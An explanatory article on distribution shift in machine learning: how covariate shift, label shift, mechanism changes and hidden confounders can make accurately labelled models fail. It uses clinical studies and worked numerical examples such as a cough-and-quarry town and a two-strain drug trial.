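# Why machine-learning models trained on correctly labelled data can still generalise poorly: hidden causal structure and distribution shift

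## What does it mean for a well-trained model to fail on new data?

Distribution shift is a difference between a machine-learning model's training data and the data it is used on. It can make a model less accurate even when every training label is correct. *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection* (Rozova, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in a system that finds self-harm cases in emergency nurses' notes. The system scored 0.84 both on unseen notes from the Melbourne hospital that supplied its training data and on notes from that hospital's next four years, but 0.78 on notes from a regional hospital 150 km outside the city.

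The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how well a system finds rare cases without raising false alarms. A perfect system scores 1, and random guessing scores roughly the share of true cases, here under 2%. Of every 100 notes the system flagged, 79 were real cases in the Melbourne test and 71 at the regional hospital. The drop is modest, and it does not show up in another common measure, the AUC, which is the chance that a true case ranks above a false one. The system's AUC was 0.99 at both hospitals.

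### What training and testing promise

Supervised learning starts from examples, each pairing an input X (a nurse's note, an X-ray) with a label Y (self-harm or not, pneumonia or not). Behind the examples stands a joint distribution P(X, Y), which gives the frequency of every combination of input and label. Training looks for a function f that predicts Y from X with little error. A loss function ℓ puts a number on each error, and the quantity one would like to minimise is the expected loss, or risk:

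R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P.

Nobody knows P, so nobody can compute this. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the n examples to hand instead:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

This procedure is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). If the examples come from several hospitals, ERM pools them and minimises the average loss over the pool.

The training average makes f look better than it is, because the procedure chose f to fit those examples. So practitioners score the finished model on a held-out test set. For a fixed f and independent test examples from P, this is just estimating a mean. With 10,000 examples and a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points. This strong guarantee requires no theory of how the model works inside, but it does require the test examples to come from the distribution the model will face later.

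Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls this assumption a contract, and one that deployment often breaks. Write P for the training distribution and Q for the deployment distribution. Then

R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + Δ,

where Δ is the cost of moving from P to Q. The equation is true by definition, but it makes plain what a held-out test set measures, which is the first term only. Zhao also gives a short proof that training data alone cannot bound the second. Suppose some inputs turn up in deployment and never in training. Two deployments could then agree with every training example and still require opposite answers on the new inputs. A learner that sees only the training data must return the same function for both, so it is wrong in at least one of them. Any promise about new data therefore rests on an assumption about how Q relates to P.

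Some clinical researchers now state this limit in their papers. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* reports an AUC of 0.816 on patients from a single Boston hospital, none of whose records were used in training. It describes the figure as evidence about one site's historical records, "and nothing beyond it".

### Environments, and accuracy inside and outside them

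An environment, which many papers call a "domain", is one setting with its own data distribution, such as a hospital, a state or a year. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on fresh data from the training distribution. Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on data from a different distribution, which may come from an environment the model never saw or from a new mixture of familiar environments.

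Environments differ partly because people collect data differently and partly because the world changes. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of models that forecast electricity demand from past usage, temperature and humidity, which fail as the climate changes and households adopt renewable energy. The change can also be quick. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the share of patients who set off an automated sepsis alert rose from 9% to 21% within about six weeks as COVID-19 reached the hospitals. These figures don't show how many of the alerts were wrong.

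*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), the best-known collection of such cases, is a benchmark of ten datasets from hospitals, wildlife cameras, satellite images and other sources. Models trained in the ordinary way did worse out of distribution on all ten. In one dataset, Camelyon17, the task is to detect tumour in small image patches from lymph-node slides. Models trained on patches from three Dutch hospitals averaged 93.2% accuracy on held-out patches from those hospitals and 70.3% on patches from another Dutch hospital.

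Koh and colleagues chose their datasets because the drops were large, so a drop in all ten is little evidence of how common failure is. They also list real shifts that made no appreciable difference, such as a change of location for a system that recognises objects in driving scenes. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues moved X-ray models between three American hospital systems, and performance fell significantly in three comparisons out of five. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, therefore seems to go too far in saying that held-out data from the same source "almost always" overstates real-world performance.

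The gap between the two accuracies may also arise because the new environment is harder. Koh and colleagues give the example of wheat heads that grow close together, which are difficult for any model to count, wherever it was trained. Training on some data from the new environment and testing there again can separate difficulty from shift. For Camelyon17, the researchers moved one slide from the new hospital into the training set and tested on that hospital's other nine. Accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. Results varied considerably between training runs, but over ten runs of each kind the difference is about three standard errors. Rozova and colleagues made a similar check by training a model only on the regional hospital's notes. With six years of notes, it reached 0.85 in cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data for testing. The regional cases were therefore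 learnable, and the Melbourne model had learned something that suited them less well.

### Four explanations to set aside

When a model performs poorly on new data, engineers usually suspect wrong labels, leakage, overfitting or too little data. These problems are all common and can occur alongside a distribution shift, so the question is whether the model still fails once they are fixed.

Labels are correct when, with rare exceptions, the recorded Y is the outcome people care about, both in training and in deployment. In the self-harm study, trained annotators applied the same definitions at both hospitals, and their agreement was 0.91 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Death is an even firmer label. In *Prognostic models for COVID-19 needed updating to warrant transportability*, van Klaveren, Zanos and colleagues (2022) tested a New York model that predicts whether a hospital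 patient will die or move to a hospice within 28 days. The model was trained on 12,163 patients from the first wave, of whom 21.0% died. In the second wave 10.1% died, and the model overestimated the risk by about five percentage points on average. Treatment and the selection of patients for admission were both changing quickly in those months, which could explain the overestimate without any error in the recorded deaths.

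Leakage means that information about the test examples slips into training. It happens easily when one patient contributes several near-identical records and a random split puts some in the training set and others in the test set, as *Artificial Intelligence and Bioengineering Approaches for Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction* warns. Leakage inflates the in-distribution score, so the gap between that score and the score on new data looks larger than it is. Camelyon17's in-distribution score of 93.2% is probably too high for this reason, since the held-out patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches. The comparison on the nine slides is not affected, because both figures come from the same new hospital. In the self-harm study, the researchers appear to have split records rather than patients, so a person who came twice could be in both sets. But the system scored just as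 well over the following four years, which suggests that any such inflation was small.

A model overfits when it closely fits accidents of the training sample, and the sign is that it does much better on training examples than on fresh ones from the same source. A rerun of Camelyon17 in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) shows no such gap: the model scored 96.8% on the training data and 96.6% on held-out patches, then 78.7% and 67.3% at two new hospitals. The held-out patches came from the same slides as the training patches, so this check would miss overfitting to the slides themselves. van Klaveren and colleagues found that the New York COVID model was underfitted, with predictions that varied too little, so it is useful evidence about the limits of correct labels but a poor example of best practice.

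A shortage of data is harder to rule out in general, because how much is enough depends on the task. The Melbourne system trained on 319,288 notes, of which perhaps 4,500 were self-harm cases. The regional model that reached 0.85 trained on fewer notes, roughly 190,000, but had the advantage of where those notes came from. More examples from P bring ERM closer to the best available function for P, but they do not help it find the best function for Q if that function is different.

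The self-harm study comes closest to a real failure to which none of the four explanations applies. No field study can rule them out completely, but an invented example can, and a language for describing causes helps in constructing one.

### Causal graphs

A causal graph is a drawing of what influences what. Its points are variables, quantities that can differ from one person or record to the next. An arrow from A to B makes A a direct cause of B: if one changed A and held everything else in the graph fixed, B would tend to change. Take four variables and four arrows:

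age → smoking, age → disease, smoking → disease, disease → cough.

Each variable has a mechanism, the process that sets its value given its direct causes. The mechanism for disease takes in a person's age and smoking and yields a probability of illness; the mechanism for cough takes in only the disease. Multiplied together, the mechanisms give the whole joint distribution:

P(age, smoking, disease, cough) = P(age) × P(smoking | age) × P(disease | age, smoking) × P(cough | disease).

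This factorisation helps in thinking about distribution shift, because a new environment may change one factor and leave the other three unchanged. For example, a retirement town has a different P(age), while a tobacco tax changes P(smoking | age).

Two variables can be correlated without either causing the other. Age is a confounder of smoking and disease because it affects both, so some of their association would remain even if smoking were harmless. *Feature salience* (2026) gives an image-recognition example in which a photographer prefers to take pictures of dogs. The photographer influences which animal appears, so a model can exploit that link. The paper found that such a model generalised poorly both when the new data included none of the photographer's pictures and when the photographer began to take pictures of cats and dogs equally often.

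The way records are selected also produces associations. Suppose a lung clinic keeps records only of people who smoke or have lung disease. Every non-smoker in its files is ill, while many of the smokers are not, so smoking appears to protect against the disease. The records are accurate, but the clinic's rule for including people created the pattern, and a model that learned it would predict poorly for the general population.

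An intervention sets a variable from outside and overrides its usual mechanism. A medicine that stops coughing does not affect the disease, because coughing does not cause it. People who do not cough are less likely to be ill, but stopping someone's cough does not change whether they have the disease. Persuading people to stop smoking does change how many fall ill, because smoking is a cause of the disease.

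### Why a predictor uses whatever helps

The formula for ERM does not represent causal direction. If the loss counts errors, the best function picks the more probable label given the input, and P(Y | X) reflects every association in the data, whatever its origin. Although cough is an effect of the disease, it is still likely to be a better predictor than either of the causes, and a model trained to detect the disease would be less accurate without it.

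In an invented town of 1,000 people, 200 have a disease. Of the sick people, 180 cough, and so do 80 of the 800 healthy people. The rule "call everyone who coughs ill" is right for 180 sick and 720 healthy people, or 90%, and no other rule based on cough alone does better. A second town has the same population, ages and smoking habits, and it also has 200 sick people, 180 of whom cough. But dust from a quarry there makes 400 of the 800 healthy people cough. In this town the rule is right for 180 sick and 400 healthy people, or 58%, whereas calling nobody ill would be right for 80%.

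The model fails in the second town because dust, which nobody had recorded, changed the mechanism for cough. Every label is correct, nothing leaked between training and test data, and the rule is too simple to overfit. A million more records from the first town would lead to the same rule, which would indeed score 90% on held-out data from that town. A model restricted to age and smoking would score the same in both towns, since the dust doesn't change those variables or their effect on the disease, but it might well have been the worse model in the first town.

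A model is likely to fail on new data when an association it relies on changes, but many non-causal associations hold steady for years. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that nothing in ERM separates causal features from merely associated ones within a single training environment. Its further claim, that any model using merely associated features will fail under distribution shift, is too strong. The cough rule would still work well in a third town with more smokers, more disease and no quarry.

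In the pneumonia study, real networks could have used such an association. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health. Ranking the pooled images by hospital alone predicted pneumonia with an AUC of 0.861, and a network could identify the hospital from the image more than 99.9% of the time. The model that Zech and colleagues trained on images from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

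Software had extracted most of the labels from radiologists' reports, so those two figures can't serve as an example of failure with correct labels. The researchers' follow-up experiment gives better evidence, because the labels came from the same process throughout and only the mix of patients changed. When they resampled the training data so that both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia, the model did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the two hospitals. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the model scored higher on new images from those two hospitals but not on images from Indiana.

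## How do covariate shift, label shift and a change of mechanism differ?

Any joint distribution of inputs and labels splits into two factors, and it does so in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y).

In the invented town where some people cough and some are ill, P(X) is the share of people who cough, and P(Y | X) is the chance that a person is ill, given that they do or do not cough. In the other product, P(Y) is the share of people who are ill, and P(X | Y) gives how often ill people and healthy people cough. The definitions of the common shifts depend on which factor stays the same. With P for training and Q for deployment, as before:

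- Covariate shift: Q(X) ≠ P(X), but Q(Y | X) = P(Y | X). ("Covariate" is a statistician's word for an input.)
- Label shift: Q(Y) ≠ P(Y), but Q(X | Y) = P(X | Y).
- Y|X shift: Q(Y | X) ≠ P(Y | X), whatever happens to the other factors.

A covariate shift cannot also be a Y|X shift, but a label shift can be and usually is. All three are defined statistically, so anyone with enough labelled data from both settings could check for them without knowing what causes what. A mechanism change is defined in terms of causes. It often produces a Y|X shift, but a Y|X shift can also have other causes.

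### One disease in four settings

The table shows the original town's rule, "call everyone who coughs ill", applied to a clinic, a quiet year and the dusty quarry town.

The clinic serves many towns like the first. People who cough are about eight times as likely to visit it as people who do not, and being ill makes no further difference. In the quiet year the disease is rarer, but ill and healthy people each cough as often as before.

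| | Original town | Clinic (covariate shift) | Quiet year (label shift) | Quarry town (mechanism change) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, cough | 180 | 513 | 45 | 180 |
| Ill, no cough | 20 | 7 | 5 | 20 |
| Healthy, cough | 80 | 228 | 95 | 400 |
| Healthy, no cough | 720 | 252 | 855 | 400 |
| P(cough) | 26% | 74.1% | 14% | 58% |
| P(ill given cough) | 69.2% | 69.2% | 32.1% | 31.0% |
| P(ill given no cough) | 2.7% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 4.8% |
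| P(ill) | 20% | 52% | 5% | 20% |
| P(cough given ill) | 90% | 98.7% | 90% | 90% |
| P(cough given healthy) | 10% | 47.5% | 10% | 50% |
| Accuracy of the rule | 90% | 76.5% | 90% | 58% |
| Accuracy of the best rule | 90% | 76.5% | 95% | 80% |

The rule's accuracy falls by 13.5 points at the clinic because the cases there are harder. Most visitors cough, and the rule is wrong about 31% of people who cough, compared with under 3% of those who don't. It is still the best rule available, so retraining on the clinic's records would produce the same one.

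In the quiet year, by contrast, accuracy stays at 90%. The rule happens to be right for nine in ten ill people and nine in ten healthy people, so the proportion of ill people doesn't affect its accuracy. But the rule is no longer the best, since predicting that nobody is ill would be 95% accurate. A model that reported probabilities would also give each coughing person a 69% chance of illness, when the correct figure is 32%.

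The quarry brings that figure down almost as far, to 31%, by a different route. Bayes' rule in its odds form separates the two:

odds of illness given cough = [P(cough | ill) / P(cough | healthy)] × [P(ill) / P(healthy)].

In the original town the odds are 9 × 1/4 = 2.25. In the quiet year they are 9 × 1/19, or 0.47, and in the quarry town 1.8 × 1/4 = 0.45. Label shift changes only the second factor, so it multiplies the odds for every input by the same number, about 0.21. The dust multiplies the odds by 0.2 for people who cough and by 1.8 for people who do not, because not coughing is weaker evidence of health when many healthy people cough.

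### Inputs that cause the label, and inputs that it causes

Knowing which way causation runs gives some reason to expect one shift rather than another. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, call a prediction problem causal when the inputs cause the label and anticausal when the label causes the inputs. Predicting from a DNA sequence how a cell will splice it is causal. Recognising a handwritten digit is anticausal: someone intends to write a 7, and the intention produces the image. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) puts the two cases into equations, which in simplified notation are:

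causal: X := N_X, then Y := f(X, N_Y)

anticausal: Y := N_Y, then X := f(Y, N_X)

The sign := means "nature sets the left side from the right", and the N terms are independent random influences.

Schölkopf and colleagues then assume that no hidden confounder affects both variables and that the mechanism is independent of its input. That is, P(effect | cause) carries no information about P(cause), and a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. When X causes Y, this applies to P(X) and P(Y | X), so covariate shift is the natural assumption. When Y causes X, it applies to P(Y) and P(X | Y), so label shift is the natural assumption.

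When covariate shift holds, label shift usually does not, and vice versa. Amos Storkey's opening chapter in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) discusses predicting lung cancer five years ahead from a person's smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke, but (passive smoking aside) it does not change the risk for someone who smokes as much as before. Suppose that 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers develop the disease, and that the share of smokers falls from half the population to a tenth. P(Y | X) does not change, but the share of patients who are smokers falls from 91% to 53%, so P(X | Y) changes and label shift does not hold.

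In the anticausal direction, a change in P(Y) alone alters P(Y | X), as in the quiet year. For covariate shift to hold instead, the frequency of the disease and the two rates of coughing would have to change together by exactly the right amounts. In the clinic, the frequency of the disease rises from 20% to 52%, the rate of coughing among people with the disease rises from 90% to 98.7%, and the rate among people without it rises from 10% to 47.5%. Choosing people by their cough produces all three changes at once. A natural change in the disease, or in what makes people cough, would almost never do so.

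There is an exception when the input determines the label, so that no input occurs with two different labels. P(Y | X) is then 0 or 1 for every input, and making a label rarer does not change it. For example, a photograph of a cat still shows a cat when cats are scarce. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, points out that covariate shift then holds even though the label causes the input. But covariate shift can also occur without label shift. If cats stay equally common but more of them are Siamese, the inputs change and so does P(X | Y), which label shift requires to stay fixed.

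The independence assumption can be partly tested without any shift. If it holds, unlabelled inputs should not help in a causal problem, where P(X) carries no information about P(Y | X), but they may help in an anticausal one. Schölkopf and colleagues sorted the datasets of three earlier studies by causal direction. In the study that predicted numerical outcomes, unlabelled inputs reduced the error on all seven anticausal datasets (p = 0.016, the lowest possible value for a two-sided test of this kind on seven datasets) and made no significant difference on the nine causal ones (p = 0.65). The two classification studies showed a similar pattern but included only one and three causal datasets. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) reports similar results for language tasks.

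This is modest support. The sorting was a matter of judgement, and nine datasets could easily be too few to detect a small benefit. The comparison also does not test whether a mechanism stays the same when its inputs change, which matters most for distribution shift.

The causal direction is also less obvious than the cough example suggests. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest asking whether the label could have come out differently if someone had edited the image beforehand. Editing a photograph of the skin would not change a biopsy result, so predicting the result from the photograph is anticausal. Editing it could change a dermatologist's rating of the photograph, so predicting the rating is causal. Labels from radiologists' reports, like most of those in the pneumonia study, are harder to classify, because a radiologist may also have seen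 blood tests. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, class credit card fraud as a causal problem, reasoning that the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. One could equally draw the arrow the other way, since a thief's having the card causes the odd purchases.

Many models use causes and effects of the label together. With age, smoking and cough as inputs, the causal graph from earlier gives

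P(disease | age, smoking, cough) ∝ P(disease | age, smoking) × P(cough | disease).

The factors P(age) and P(smoking | age) have dropped out, so if more people take up smoking and nothing else changes, a model with all three inputs faces a covariate shift. A model whose only input is the cough faces a label shift, because the disease has become more common but ill people cough as much as before. The kind of shift therefore depends on the model's inputs as well as on what changed in the world. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) gives a general condition for inputs that include both causes and effects of the label. Covariate shift requires that the change of environment has no direct influence on the effects, and quarry dust violates this condition because it affects the cough directly.

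### The names in the literature

Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the term "covariate shift" in 2000, in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, for situations such as sample surveys, where the people observed differ from the population. His definition mentioned only the difference in P(X). Storkey's chapter listed six kinds of shift, including covariate shift and "prior probability shift", an older name for label shift. The other four describe how a shift comes about: biased selection, deliberate rebalancing of rare classes, a change in measurement, and a change in the mix of data sources.

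By 2012, researchers were using these terms inconsistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found papers that defined covariate shift by an unchanged P(Y | X) and one that defined it by a changed P(Y | X). They proposed reserving "covariate shift" for causal problems and "prior probability shift" for anticausal ones, which would rule out the clinic in the table. Their own paper defines prior probability shift inconsistently, by an unchanged P(X | Y) in the formal definition and by an unchanged P(Y | X) in the conclusion a few pages later.

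Covariate shift and label shift now have fairly settled statistical meanings, but "concept shift" and "conditional shift" do not. The quarry town is a good test, because more people cough there and the disease is as common as before:

- In *Environment and Distribution Shift*, concept shift means that the definition of a label changes, as the names of soft drinks do across the United States. The quarry town is not a case of it.
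- Moreno-Torres and colleagues would call it concept shift, since P(X | Y) changes in an anticausal problem and P(Y) does not.
- Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, keep "concept shift" for a change in P(Y | X) with P(X) constant, which excludes the quarry town. Their name for it would be "anti-causal features shift".
- Under the definitions of Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, it is both a concept shift, because P(Y | X) changes, and a conditional shift, because P(X | Y) does.

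Abdelsamea and colleagues also list differences between scanners under both covariate shift and conditional shift. Both terms can apply if every image still determines its label, but if the same grey patch means tumour on one scanner and healthy tissue on another, P(Y | X) has changed and there is no covariate shift. It helps to check the formula next to these terms in a paper.

### One statistical change, several causes

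In both the quiet year and the quarry town, the chance that a coughing person is ill drops to just under a third. Doctors who saw only coughing patients could not tell the two situations apart. Butler and colleagues make the same point more generally, that P(Y | X) may change because a mechanism has changed, because selection distorts the records, or because a hidden confounder has a new distribution, and that each cause calls for a different response.

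Their example of a changed mechanism is a fictional sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. The investigators notice that the input distribution is different there, treat the problem as a covariate shift and reweight the data, but this helps little. Then they discover that the hospitals use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient. The way patients' conditions are measured has changed, while the disease and the patients have not, so the hospital needs to calibrate its equipment.

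The mechanism that changes need not be the one that produces the label. Butler and colleagues describe a model that predicts severe dementia within two years, with a prescription for the drug donepezil among its inputs. At a clinic that prescribes the drug only to patients with advanced symptoms, a prescription is a sign that severe dementia is near. It means much less at a clinic that prescribes the drug at the first symptoms, so the model raises false alarms there. Apart from any effect of the drug itself, the course of the disease is the same at both clinics and only the doctors' policy differs.

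The type of shift that selection causes depends on what the selection is based on. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* gives the example of estimating a tumour's volume from CT scans. If researchers discard noisy scans, they select on the input alone, so P(Y | X) stays the same and the shift is a covariate shift, as at the cough clinic. Selecting on the label alone, for example by recruiting equal numbers of ill and healthy people, causes a label shift. Selecting on both can change P(Y | X) in almost any way. Butler and colleagues imagine a specialised hospital that admits people for severe asthma or severe heart failure. Among its patients, asthma appears to protect against readmission for heart failure, just as smoking appeared to protect against disease in the lung clinic's files. The pattern would be weaker or absent at a community hospital with looser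 admission rules.

Castro and colleagues propose names for shifts in medical imaging that identify more clearly where each shift comes from. They add a hidden variable Z for the patient's true anatomy, which the image X measures imperfectly.

| Name | What changes | Examples | Rough equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population shift | P(Z), in causal problems | Age, diet, genetics | Covariate shift |
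| Annotation shift | P(Y given X), in causal problems | Labelling policy, annotators' experience | Concept shift |
| Prevalence shift | P(Y), in anticausal problems | How common the disease is, balance of cases and controls | Label shift |
| Manifestation shift | P(Z given Y), in anticausal problems | How the disease shows in the body | Conditional shift |
| Acquisition shift | P(X given Z), in either | Scanner, resolution, protocol | Domain shift |

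Manifestation shift and acquisition shift both change P(X | Y), but manifestation shift changes how the disease appears in the body, while acquisition shift changes only how it appears in the image. The distinction is useful because a hospital can adjust how it produces its images. Annotation shift is a borderline case for models trained on correct labels. When doctors replaced the Sepsis-2 criteria, which were based on inflammation, with Sepsis-3, which is based on organ dysfunction, old labels remained correct under the old definition but no longer recorded the outcome doctors now cared about.

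Real changes seldom fit just one category. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* compared its data with Castro and colleagues' list of five kinds of shift and found all five relevant. In its test sets, 36 of 78 masses were malignant at Duke University, 27 of 103 at Emory University and 447 of 449 in a dataset from the company iCAD. The iCAD figure must largely reflect how the cases were chosen. The patients' ages also differed, so the model's drop in performance could not be attributed to prevalence alone.

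Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought in 2012 that changes in both factors at once were rarer than changes in only one, and impossible to correct. Butler and colleagues hold that in healthcare they are "more common than not". Neither group counted cases, but the later view seems more plausible, because even one decision can alter several factors. In another of Butler and colleagues' examples, wider screening for lung cancer finds patients before they have lost much weight. They draw this as a single arrow from the screening policy to weight loss. But the label is a diagnosis, and wider screening should also produce more diagnoses, at least at first, so P(Y) would change along with P(X | Y).

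A Y|X shift can also occur when a hidden confounder becomes more or less common, even if the mechanisms for the inputs and the label are the same everywhere and nobody has selected the records. Storkey suspected that a changed mix of sources, which works in much the same way, "may be the most common form" of shift.

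## How can a variable nobody recorded make a good model wrong?

A model's inputs leave out much of what affects the label. Call one of the missing variables U, and suppose it takes only a few values. The rules of probability then give

P(Y | X) = Σ_u P(Y, u | X) = Σ_u P(Y | X, u) × P(u | X).

The first step sorts the cases that share an input into groups by their value of U. The second writes each group's contribution as the product of P(Y | X, u), the link between input and label within the group, and P(u | X), the group's share of the cases with input X. A model trained only on X and Y therefore learns an average over the groups. If deployment contains the same groups in different proportions, the average changes even though the link within each group stays the same.

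### A drug trial with two strains

In an invented trial, a coin toss decides whether each patient with an infection receives a drug (X = 1) or not (X = 0). The label is whether the patient recovers within a week. The infection has two strains, and nobody tests for them. With strain A (U = 0), 90% of patients recover on the drug and 10% without it. With strain B (U = 1) the drug does harm: 30% recover on it and 70% without it. Strain B makes up 10% of the training cases and 90% of the cases in a later wave of the trial, where doctors use the model. For treated patients the formula gives

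training: P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.84

deployment: P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.36.

| Per 1,000 patients | Training | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Strain A, drug: recovered / not | 405 / 45 | 45 / 5 |
| Strain A, no drug: recovered / not | 45 / 405 | 5 / 45 |
| Strain B, drug: recovered / not | 15 / 35 | 135 / 315 |
| Strain B, no drug: recovered / not | 35 / 15 | 315 / 135 |
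| P(drug) | 50% | 50% |
| P(recovered) | 50% | 50% |
| P(recovered given drug) | 84% | 36% |
| P(recovered given no drug) | 16% | 64% |
| Accuracy of "predict X" | 84% | 36% |
| Accuracy of the best rule without the strain | 84% | 64% |
| Accuracy of the best rule with the strain | 88% | 72% |

The best rule for the training data is "predict X", meaning recovery for treated patients and no recovery for the others. Its accuracy falls from 84% to 36%, which is worse than guessing, when strain B's share rises from 10% to 90%. If that share is s, the rule's accuracy is 0.9 − 0.6s, so it drops below half once s passes two-thirds.

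In both waves, half the patients receive the drug and half recover, so P(X) and P(Y) stay the same. Every label is correct, and each strain responds to the drug as it always did. The usual correction for covariate shift reweights the training cases by Q(X)/P(X), and the usual one for label shift reweights them by Q(Y)/P(Y). Here every weight would be 1, so neither correction would change the model.

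The coin toss also rules out confounding, so the training data give an unbiased estimate of the drug's average effect, which is to raise the recovery rate from 16% to 84%. In the later wave, the drug lowers the rate on average, from 64% to 36%. A model built on the training data therefore fails in the later wave, even though X causes Y and the trial measured its effect properly.

Some hidden variables do no such damage. If U makes no difference to the label once X is known, a change in U's distribution does not change P(Y | X). The same is true if X reveals U completely, because P(u | X) is then 0 or 1 in every environment. *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses simulations in which the inputs reveal neither the hidden variable nor the label, since otherwise the original model would have remained the best one.

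### When the hidden variable also affects the inputs

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, use three causal graphs to describe what a change in U can do:

- U → Y → X, which produces label shift.
- U → X → Y, which produces covariate shift.
- U → X and U → Y, with a further arrow between X and Y. U is a hidden confounder, and P(X), P(Y), P(X | Y) and P(Y | X) can all change at once.

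The drug trial needs a fourth graph, X → Y ← U, because the strain affects recovery but not who receives the drug. In all four graphs, P(X, Y | U) is the same in every environment, but a model can't use this directly if its data don't include U.

Confounding adds a complication because the inputs then carry information about U. Reddy and colleagues show this with a simulated regression where Y depends on an observed X and a hidden U, and U has a different average in each environment. Y rises with X within every environment, but a linear regression on the pooled data predicts that Y falls as X rises, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Three methods designed for distribution shift behaved similarly. Invariant risk minimisation trains one predictor to be optimal in every environment at once, V-REx penalises differences in error between environments, and Group DRO minimises the error in the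 worst environment.

The equations that the paper gives for a related simulation make the reversal easy to follow:

X = 0.3U + noise

Y = X − 2U + noise.

With U held fixed, one more unit of X adds one unit to Y. The two training environments have average values of U of −2 and 2. Between them the average of X rises from −0.6 to 0.6, while the average of Y falls from 3.4 to −3.4. The slope that a regression finds in the pooled data is

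1 − 0.6V / (0.09V + σ²),

where V is the variance of U in the pool and σ² is the variance of the noise in X. If U is constant within each environment, V is 4. With σ² = 1, a value chosen here for illustration, the slope is −0.76 instead of 1.

A reversed slope does not always make predictions worse, though. In the simulation's two test environments, U averages 0 and 4. With the illustrative values, and ignoring the noise in Y, the pooled regression has a mean squared error of about 20 in these environments, compared with 32 for a predictor that uses the true slope of 1. The pooled slope is wrong about the effect of X, but it partly captures the relationship between X and U, which the true slope leaves out.

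To recover the right slope, Reddy and colleagues gave the regression summary statistics of X for each environment, such as its mean and quantiles. In the equations above, the mean of X is 0.3 times the mean of U, so a model can learn

Y ≈ X − 6.7 × (mean of X in this environment).

This formula also works in the test environment where U averages 4, far from anything in training, but only because the effects of U are linear. Adding a recorded variable that depends on U improved the predictions further, and a model given U itself did best. In non-linear simulations where the environments barely overlapped, the summary statistics helped somewhat and the additional variables helped most.

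Reddy and colleagues also offer a theorem, which they use to argue that a model must learn relationships specific to each environment. (They think this helps explain why models that use every available input do well on real tables.) The theorem concerns mutual information, I(A; B), which is the number of bits that one variable reveals about another on average. Write E for the environment, φ(X) for the model's internal representation of the input and Ŷ for its prediction. For a hidden confounder, the theorem states that

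I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ(X); Y | E) − I(φ(X); Y | Ŷ).

This cannot be true in general. When X causes Y, the proof relies on two inequalities, I(φ(X); E | Y) ≥ I(φ(X); E) and I(Y; E) ≥ I(Y; E | φ(X)). But the differences I(φ(X); E | Y) − I(φ(X); E) and I(Y; E | φ(X)) − I(Y; E) are always equal, so both inequalities can hold only if both differences are zero.

The drug trial becomes a counterexample if the strain also has a very weak influence on who gets the drug, which makes the strain a confounder. When equal numbers of patients from the two waves are pooled and the model's prediction is X, the prediction carries about 0.03 bits of information about recovery. Within each wave, it carries 0.21 bits on average. According to the theorem, these two figures should be equal, because the last term is zero when the prediction is X itself. Despite this error, the practical advice still holds, at least in this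 example, because someone who knows which wave a patient belongs to learns about seven times as much about recovery from the treatment as someone who does not.

### Asthma and pneumonia

A hidden variable can also lie on the path from an input to the label. A well-known case comes from a mid-1990s project that used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of the systems learned a rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death.

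The rule was true of the data. Pneumonia patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment there was so effective that they died less often than other patients. The dataset they studied covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. It had 46 inputs, including age, blood pressure, laboratory results and X-ray findings, but none recorded the treatment. In terms of the mixture formula, with U as treatment,

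P(death | asthma) = Σ_u P(death | asthma, u) × P(u | asthma).

Suppose that 5% of asthmatic patients die if they receive intensive care and 20% die if they don't (invented figures). If 95% of them receive it, 5.75% die, well below the dataset's average of 10.9%. If only 10% receive it, 18.5% die. A hospital that sent asthmatic patients home because the model rated them as low-risk would reduce the share receiving intensive care, and so make the model wrong.

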